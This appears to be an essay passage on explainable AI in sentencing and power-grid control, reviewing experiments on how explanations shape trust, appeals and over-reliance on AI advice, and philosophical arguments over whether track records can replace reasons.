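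Suppose a court's software mistakenly counts another man's convictions against a defendant, and the court explains the resulting score to the defendant. The explanation may make him more willing to accept the decision, which researchers measure with questions about trust and fairness. It may help him understand the software better, which they can test by asking him to predict its output for someone else. It may help the judge make a better decision, which they can test only if they know what the right decision was. It may also enable the defendant to contest the score by finding the other man's convictions and getting the court to remove them. An explanation can make him more willing to accept the decision without enabling him to contest the score, and it may reassure him so much that he never looks for the mistake.

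### Losing a case and hearing why

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* describes an experiment in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. All three groups answered questions on seven-point scales.

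| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process (affective trust) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

These are large changes for a few lines of text. But if the scales ran from 1 to 7, the midpoint is 4, so even participants who received an explanation still leaned towards an appeal on average.

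More surprisingly, the two explanations had similar effects on the intention to appeal. Explaining how the AI had reached its recommendation reduced it by 0.93 points, and explaining how the AI works in general reduced it by 0.80. This is surprising because a general explanation can be the same for every litigant, like the five cautions in Wisconsin's presentence reports, and gives the loser nothing specific to dispute.

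The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel that the court respects them. Perceived respect accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship between explanations and trust. This could benefit people who lose in court, because they have to live with the result and a hopeless appeal takes time and money. But some of them have good grounds for an appeal, and an explanation that persuades them to give up harms them.

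The average intention to appeal can't distinguish these two cases. Imagine 1,000 people who lose, 100 of them because of a mistake. Without an explanation, half of them appeal. The court then tries two explanations, one that helps people see whether there was a mistake and one that only makes them feel respected:

| | Appeals by the 100 wronged people | Appeals by the other 900 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
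| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Informative explanation | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Reassuring explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 |

Both explanations cut appeals by a fifth, but with the first, 40 more mistakes reach an appeal court, and with the second, 10 more go uncorrected. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to vary whether the decision was right and whether the explanation was true or revealed a mistake. The Dublin announcement describes no such variation, and no group that received a false or empty explanation. The ruling was also imaginary, so there was no actual decision that an explanation could get right or wrong. The experiment is good evidence about whether people accept decisions, but almost no evidence about their ability to contest them.

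Other experiments on acceptance have had differing results. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that ordinary people considered AI judges less fair than human ones, and that the gap narrowed if litigants got a hearing or the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. People seemed to prefer human judges mostly because they thought humans would be more accurate and thorough. If so, evidence about accuracy should matter to people as much as an explanation does.

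Pfeuffer, a psychologist in Eichstätt, helped run an online experiment in which 929 people judged AI systems that allocate resources. Whether participants got what they wanted was the strongest single predictor of how fair and trustworthy they found the system, and the evidence was against transparency having an overall effect. This doesn't quite contradict the Dublin result, because everyone in that experiment had lost and the setting was a court. But it means an agency could report high acceptance simply because it approves most applications.

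Actual litigants might respond differently again. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a research review, found no study of how AI had affected people whose cases it had helped to triage, advise on or decide in UK justice settings. Evaluators had mostly asked the people who operate the systems.

### A reason with nothing in it

Psychologists had evidence in the 1970s that people may respond to the form of a reason rather than its content. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter asked people at a university copying machine if she or he could go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, and the rest heard an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use the machine. The researchers called a request small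 if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large request | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but it had no effect when the favour was large, presumably because people listened more closely when they stood to lose more time.

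The famous part of this result comes from only 30 people. When the request was small, 9 of 15 agreed without a reason and 14 of 15 agreed with the empty one. If the empty reason had no effect, a gap at least this big in either direction would still occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Their prototype recommended food and gave users a real explanation, an empty one or none. Users who received empty explanations trusted the system about as much as those who received real ones. But the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, too few to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally effective. The study makes it plausible that the problem occurs with algorithms too, but it doesn't measure how common it is.

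"It was trained on data" is an empty reason, like the remark about making copies, because it is true of every learned model. A defendant facing ten years in prison may well notice this, since he has far more at stake than someone in a queue. The UK adults in the court experiment, however, had nothing to lose by accepting an imaginary ruling, which made them more like the people who got the small request. Real litigants may therefore be harder to satisfy than the Dublin figures suggest. Repeating the experiment with an additional group that receives an empty reason would show how much of the gain in trust depends on content.

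### Feeling informed and predicting the output

Explanations can also seem more helpful than they are. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions* describes four experiments with 731 people, who saw an AI's decisions about drinking and driving or chemical safety. Some got counterfactual explanations and others got causal ones. For example, a causal explanation for a refused loan would be that the applicant asked for a large amount.

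Participants judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but those who saw counterfactuals predicted the AI's decisions no more accurately than those who saw causes. In a second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the cases, and counterfactuals did improve their accuracy. Whether counterfactuals appeared to help therefore depended on whether the test measured perceived helpfulness, understanding of the AI, or the accuracy of people's own decisions.

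Trust may have little to do with comprehension either. In a pilot study, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), people who thought an automated process was fair also tended to trust whoever was responsible for the decision, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation between finding the process fair and finding the explanation understandable was only 0.23, which was not statistically significant in such a small study. Participants rated understandability themselves, and the study didn't test whether they had understood the explanations.

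Researchers may also be testing the wrong kind of understanding. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that most explanations cover only the mechanics, such as how a model weighs its inputs. Affected people also want to know what the system is for, how the organisation uses it, and which norms and values guide that use. Eric Loomis, for example, had an interest in knowing that Northpointe had designed COMPAS to help corrections officials, not sentencing judges. He could use that fact in an argument without understanding the formula. Theirs is a position paper and does not report an experiment.

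### When advice comes with an explanation

For an operator or a judge, the outcome that matters most is whether the decisions get better. Suppose an operator has to accept or reject a controller's yes-or-no advice. If she rejects it in $m$ cases, and it was wrong in a share $q$ of those, then compared with always accepting it she gains

$$mq-m(1-q)=m(2q-1)$$

correct decisions. She improves on the controller only if more than half of her rejections fall on bad advice. If the controller is right 80 times out of 100 and she rejects its advice 20 times at random, she spoils 16 good decisions and repairs 4, so the two together are right only 68 times. A good explanation should raise $q$ by helping her see which advice is wrong.

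Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people who work with an AI in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants sorted beer and book reviews into positive and negative ones and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either did alone. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further. It made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The AI systems are long out of date and the participants weren't professionals, but the problem persists in later research.

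Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something looked more promising. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the people tended to make its results worse, as the operator did when she rejected its advice at random.

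This meta-analysis covers experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, so it can't show how people work with newer models. It also averages over very different tasks, so someone designing a tool for one control room should care more about when combining people with a model helped than about the average.

Some of the clearest tests of over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, have involved doctors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73.0 percent of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised this by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with explanations that highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The researchers also tested deliberately biased models,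 such as one that relied on a patient's weight to predict heart failure. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, and the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant. The highlighted areas could have alerted the clinicians to the bias, but mostly they didn't.

Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that gave six cases and advice from GPT-4o to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the others. The trial is small, and real advice is rarely wrong half the time, but the doctors were free to ignore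 the advice they were given.

Judges, by contrast, seem to give AI advice little weight. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on what judges decide before trial and at sentencing. This fits the Malaysian pilot, in which judges reportedly departed from most of the recommendations. The review also notes that little is known about which judges respond to such advice and under what conditions.

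The best experiment took place in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a pretrial risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score was a published points system based on nine facts, so the judge could read the whole calculation. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge. The trial gives no reason to expect that making a score readable will improve a judge's decisions.

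### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Giving people a recommendation with an explanation encourages them to ask whether the explanation sounds right. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) that software should leave out the recommendation, an approach he calls evaluative AI. The user proposes a possible answer, the software gives the evidence for and against it, and the user can then ask about another. This is closer to how people diagnose problems, and it lets them consider the second-best answer too.

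One way to calculate such evidence is the weight of evidence, which compares how likely an observation $e$ is if a hypothesis $h$ is true and if it is false:

$$\text{woe}(h:e)=\ln\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \text{not } h)}$$

Evidence has a positive weight if it supports the hypothesis and a negative weight if it counts against it. Suppose an operator wonders whether line 11 is overloaded. A sensor reading of 1.1 may be nine times as likely if the line is overloaded as if it is not, which gives a weight of $\ln 9\approx2.2$. But the flows on the neighbouring lines look normal, which may be six times as likely if line 11 is fine, and this gives a weight of $-\ln 6\approx-1.8$. If the two observations are independent given the true state of the line, the weights add up to 0.4, so together the observations multiply the odds of an overload by only 1.5. If the system had just advised her to relieve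 line 11 and cited the sensor reading, she would not have known how evenly balanced the evidence was. Seeing both weights gives her a reason to check the sensor.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this design in *Towards the New XAI* by asking people to estimate whether a house's price was low, medium or high. People who got evidence for and against each answer made more accurate decisions than those who got a recommendation with an explanation. They also relied less on the model when it was wrong, but were slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the participants weren't experts and the stakes were low.

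GridOptions, which shows Dutch grid operators several plans and their effects, already takes a similar approach. In Trinity College Dublin's *AI and the future of judicial systems*, Brian Barry, a law professor there, suggests that AI could act as a devil's advocate and test a judge's decision before she hands it down. A judge who had settled on a four-year sentence would see the best arguments for two years and for six. This is only a proposal, and because the software selects the evidence, it can still steer the judge by leaving something out. Considering the other arguments also takes time, which a judge with a long list of short hearings may not have.

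Another approach is to make the AI's answers easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to verify. This suggests that the clinicians struggled partly because a highlighted X-ray takes nearly as much expertise to check as a plain one. A grid operator who can rerun a switching action in a simulator can check the AI's advice much more easily.

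Users may not like the designs that help them most. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide before they saw the AI's answer. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but the 199 participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it the most. A control room that chose its software by a satisfaction survey could therefore pick the version that leads operators to accept the most bad advice.

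High acceptance is weak evidence that an explanation is good. People may accept an explanation because it is informative, but also because they feel respected, got what they wanted or didn't have to think hard. A court that wants to know whether its explanations work should plant mistakes in some test files and count how many people find them.

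## Is a good track record enough without reasons?

Instead of explaining its model, an organisation could point to its results, such as a controller that has kept a grid running for ten years or a risk tool that has predicted rearrest better than judges do. Some philosophers think such a record is enough, while others think no record can replace reasons. I think the answer differs between grid control and sentencing, mainly because we can see when a grid fails but not whether a sentence was right.

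### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on results without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it eased pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century but are still unsure how it works. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they have a fairly complete theory of the forces on it. Doctors often have no comparable theory of a disease, so London thinks it matters more to test carefully whether a treatment works than to explain why.

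Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons used to remove as much of the breast as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took large doses of vitamins, which many expected to help, developed cancer and died more often than the comparison group. London therefore thinks a general preference for simpler but less accurate models would lead to more deaths. He adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that clinicians routinely overestimate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods, which often outperform them.

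He requires much more than a good track record. He wants developers to test a system against the usual care in forward-looking trials, find the conditions in which it breaks down, and restrict it to the tasks it has passed tests on.

The restriction to tested tasks is important. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others, because hospitals had sent such patients straight to intensive care and more of them had survived. Using the network to decide whom to send home could have killed people. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, so the mistake would be to use it for an untested question. That's true, but Rich Caruana and his colleagues noticed the danger because they saw a rule about asthma in a readable model trained on the same records.

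Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that interpretability is usually the real aim. People want it to catch errors, prevent discrimination or settle a disagreement between a model and an expert, and she argues they can often do these things in other ways. The case of the racist classifiers that fooled LIME and SHAP supports her argument, since a simple audit would have exposed them. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks automated systems can hardly serve the purposes for which people want explanations, if at all. She recommends judging such systems by their outcomes.

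Judging a system by its outcomes requires some agreement about which outcomes are good. A patient and her doctor usually both want her to recover, and she can refuse lithium if she distrusts it. A defendant, however, can't refuse his sentence, which the court may intend to be unpleasant. Even within medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments, finds a convincing case against opaque systems that act on their own, though not against every opaque tool.

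### Do judges meet the standard we set for machines?

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics demand more of machines than of people. A judge explains a sentence by giving practical reasons, such as the seriousness of the offence, and nobody asks her to describe the activity in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues think a comparable account from a machine should be enough. It might list the factors that counted for and against a person.

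There is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In one study in Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. But the shoppers had no real differences to go on, so the study is weaker evidence about a judge whose cases do differ.

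Sentences for the same case can also differ widely. In a study that Partridge and Eldridge published in 1974, 50 American federal judges read identical case files and wrote down the sentences they would give. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Federal sentencing guidelines were later introduced to narrow such gaps. Each of the 50 judges could presumably have written a respectable opinion supporting her sentence. A judge's written reasons may therefore explain her sentence much less well than they seem to, and anyone who demands reasons from machines has to concede this.

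People ask for less explanation from human decision-makers than from machines. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because we mistakenly believe that we understand how other people decide (reported by Emma Young for the British Psychological Society, 2022).

Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. They would accept a stricter standard for machines if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

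Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that concern about opaque AI could be justified even if people are just as opaque, because the two may be opaque in very different ways. Courts have centuries of experience with tired, prejudiced and ambitious judges, and have rules on appeals and conflicts of interest to deal with them, but they have no comparable experience of how neural networks go wrong. Giving reasons can also change how people behave. If a judge says in open court that she goes easy on first offenders, the next first offender's lawyer will hold her to it. A language model's stated reasons may not constrain its next decision in this way.

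The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its stability software relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle. When that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. In the everyday terms that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, the software "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That explanation would not help an engineer, who needs to know that one faulty sensor was enough to make the software do this.

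Engineers can find such a flaw and change the design, but nobody can redesign a judge's brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we're more responsible for how our machines decide than for how other people decide, so we should hold machines to a stricter standard unless the drawbacks are too great. I find this persuasive for software whose rules somebody wrote. For a deep network, the example shows how valuable an explanation of the design would be, but engineers may not be able to get one.

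### Ten good years on the grid

A grid controller has a fairly uncontroversial goal, which is to keep the power on at a reasonable cost without overloading anything. Engineers can usually see within minutes whether a switch relieved an overload. A controller that makes a decision every five minutes makes about a million in ten years, and the utility can compare its results with those of human operators. I don't think anyone has a complaint if the utility relies on that record for everyday switching.

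Most of those million decisions are easy, however. Suppose the region had only five severe disturbances in the ten years and the controller handled all of them. Using the same calculation as for a retrained controller after a blackout, the utility can say with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate in severe disturbances is at most

$$1-0.05^{1/5}\approx 0.45$$

A system with a perfect ten-year record that includes only five severe disturbances could still fail in almost half of all such disturbances. Its failure rate could be even higher if future disturbances differ from those five. The 737 Max had carried passengers for more than a year before its first crash.

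Simulations can extend the track record, and an explanation can help with disturbances that nobody thought to simulate, for example by revealing that the controller depends on one sensor. Grote takes a similar view of medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem insofar as it makes a model less likely to work on new patients or harder for clinicians to use well. On this view, explanations are a tool for making the controller safer, and a utility that found a better tool could drop them without wronging anybody.

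But a grid operator faces a different kind of decision when there isn't enough power for everyone and she must cut off some districts to save the rest. A controller could have a perfect record of preventing blackouts and still cut off the same poor district every time, perhaps because its lines are the easiest to disconnect. The residents could fairly ask why it is always them, and the operator couldn't answer by citing the number of blackouts avoided. London's argument is about how well a system reaches its goal, so he would have to concede that it doesn't cover how to share the burdens.

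### No outcome shows that a sentence was right

It's much harder to say what a good record in sentencing would consist of. Courts punish people for several purposes, and each would need a different record:

| Aim | What would count as success | What a record can show |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | The punishment fits the crime | Whether similar crimes got similar sentences, but not whether any of them fitted |
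| Deterrence | Fewer other people commit the crime | Crime rates under different policies, but hardly ever the effect of one sentence |
| Protection | The defendant commits fewer crimes | Arrests after release, but not what he would have done if the court had released him earlier |

The aims can also conflict. The 22-year-old man with three prior offences may deserve a shorter sentence because he is young, but his youth may also mean that a longer one would keep the public safer. American federal law requires judges to consider all three aims but doesn't specify how much each should count. If a model recommends six years and a judge prefers four, no later event will show which sentence was right.

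Protection comes closest to having a measurable outcome, but even there the record doesn't show what detained people would have done if released. Suppose a court assesses 1,000 defendants before trial, releases the 600 with the lowest scores and detains the other 400. Police rearrest 120 of those released, or 20 percent. The court would have the same records whether 240 or 80 of the detained people would have been rearrested if released. If the number is 240, the tool sorted the defendants well. If it is 80, which is also 20 percent, the tool did no better than random selection, and the court detained 320 people who would not have been rearrested.

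This also makes the feedback one-sided. A mistaken release may be reported in the newspapers, but a mistaken detention never comes to light, so a court that tried to learn from its visible mistakes would detain more and more people. Researchers can partly make up for the missing information by comparing lenient and strict judges who handle similar cases. They can then learn something about the average defendant, but not whether a particular defendant would have reoffended.

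Human judges can't show a better track record. According to The New York Review of Books, the former federal judge Katherine Forrest admits that she based sentences partly on her own predictions of who would reoffend and still doesn't know whether those predictions were accurate. She thinks good AI could in theory help, but that current tools, with error rates of 30 to 40 percent, give only an illusion of accuracy.

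*Artificial Intelligence and Sentencing* argues that we can't call a change an improvement without knowing which ideal it is supposed to bring us closer to. It is responding to a proposal, which it attributes to a legal scholar named Chiao, that we ask only whether a machine would do better than the judges we have, not whether it would be perfect. The paper suggests comparing human and AI judges by whether they can make legitimate decisions. This seems right to me, and it means that we can't argue from a track record in sentencing until someone has defended a view of what sentences are for.

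### What people need reasons for

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, starts with the people affected by decisions. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), she recalls Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom officials arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge or the rules. As a result, he can't obey the rules or show that the officials have made a mistake. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account.

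She argues that people have a right to explanations if these protect an important interest better than the alternatives do, without imposing too great a burden. The right applies to powerful institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including courts, whether the opacity comes from an algorithm or a bureaucracy. Institutions would have to explain their rules and, with the help of experts provided free of charge, how those rules affect people in general. That may not fully explain one defendant's score.

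Her argument is especially strong in sentencing, because people generally accept that punishment is legitimate only if the person could have avoided it by following the rules. The 22-year-old man could have avoided prison by not offending. But if the court adds two years because a score counts his youth and unemployment against him, no law set out how he could have avoided the extra time. A more accurate score wouldn't change that. An explanation wouldn't either, because he can't change his age, but it would at least let him object.

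Her argument matters less for the power grid. Residents don't need to plan around each switching decision or contest it, and the operator needs the controller's reasons so that she can work safely, not so that she can defend herself against it. But if the utility chooses which districts lose power, the residents have much the same interest as the defendant in knowing and challenging the rule.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who govern owe explanations to the whole community. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Governing power is legitimate only if reasonably competent members of the community can work out that the people who hold it have proper authority and use it properly. An explanation that only gives people a feeling of understanding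 would therefore fail his test.

Lazar also argues for treating algorithms differently from individual judges, because the head of Northpointe could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling its engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness in COMPAS. Zerilli and colleagues deny that scale justifies a special standard for machines, partly because a supreme court's rulings also bind everyone. But unlike a software company, a supreme court gets its authority from a constitution and publishes its reasoning.

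*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view as requiring the people in charge to show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. A utility could probably do most of this with published safety standards, test results and public investigations of failures. A court system could satisfy much of Lazar's demand by publishing similar documents, but an individual defendant would still have no explanation of his own sentence. We therefore need something like Vredenburgh's argument as well as Lazar's.

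Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas point out in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that people can also understand a rule perfectly and still not know why it should be the rule. Suppose an employer's model marks down everyone who applies for a job using the web browser that came with their computer. A rejected applicant can easily understand this rule without knowing whether it is a fair or sensible way to choose employees. Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built a model, including why they chose its data and its goal, so that others can judge those choices.

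A strange rule is less of a problem on the grid. If a controller never opens line 12 while substation 8 is split, engineers can test this rule in a simulator even if it seems unintuitive. A court can't use a simulator to decide whether to punish people according to the rule that predicts arrest for every man aged 18 to 20.

Afrouzi rejects even AI judges that predict human rulings perfectly. He illustrates his objection with a Martian that predicts every judgment by calculating the motion of particles. If the Martian orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, it can only answer that the particles were arranged so that a human judge would have printed that order. That doesn't give Tom a reason why he ought to pay. Afrouzi thinks correlations in legal texts are just as irrelevant to Tom's question.

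He sets a very low standard for human judges. A judge who mechanically applies a bad rule still meets that standard, because a rule is at least the right kind of thing to offer as a reason. He also thinks past judgments often don't determine one right answer in advance, so an outcome is right partly because a fair process produced it. If a machine matched the judges' results by some other process, its results wouldn't have the same authority.

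This argument does not apply to grid controllers. Afrouzi objects to a robojudge that itself decides the sentence. He does not object to an economist who forecasts markets from correlations, because nobody expects a forecast to justify anything. He also accepts breathalysers, because the law imposes the obligation on the driver and the device only supplies a fact. By the same reasoning, a court might use a risk score as a forecast if the judge had her own legal grounds for the sentence.

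Juries are his hardest case, because they give no reasons for their verdicts. He calls this objection powerful and isn't sure his replies succeed. One reply is that jurors decide questions of fact, which don't need a moral or legal rationale, but he admits the same reasoning might allow an AI juror. I also doubt his claim that all relevant AI merely predicts from correlations. A program that applies written sentencing rules to a formal description of the case seems to meet his low standard for judges, even if a language model prepared the description.

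### What better evidence could settle

Part of this dispute is about facts. Rudin thinks people usually give up no accuracy by using a readable model for data in tables. If she is right, London's warning about lost lives doesn't apply there. For any task where she is wrong, we need to know how much accuracy is lost and how many mistakes an explanation helps people correct.

Suppose an opaque system wrongly decides 1,000 of 10,000 benefit claims, and a readable one wrongly decides 1,200. The readable system ends up with fewer mistakes if its explanations help people correct over 200 more errors than they would with the opaque one. An agency could measure this with test claims whose right answers it knows. If people fail to find the errors, as the clinicians mostly failed to notice the biased models, supporters of explanations should accept that the explanations didn't improve the decisions,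 though they could still argue that claimants were owed them.

Researchers can also test whether stated reasons constrain judges more than they constrain machines. If judges who give a reason in one case don't follow it in the next, the argument for holding judges and machines to different standards is much weaker.

Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Suppose a model that is never wrong predicts that the 22-year-old man will commit another burglary if the court releases him next year. A judge who mainly wants to protect the public would hold him longer, while one who thinks punishment should fit the past crime would release him on time, because he hasn't yet done anything to deserve another year. The judges agree on all the facts, and the model's accuracy doesn't settle which aim should take priority. The man has a stake in that question too, but he can't argue his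 side unless someone tells him that the forecast is the reason for the extra year.
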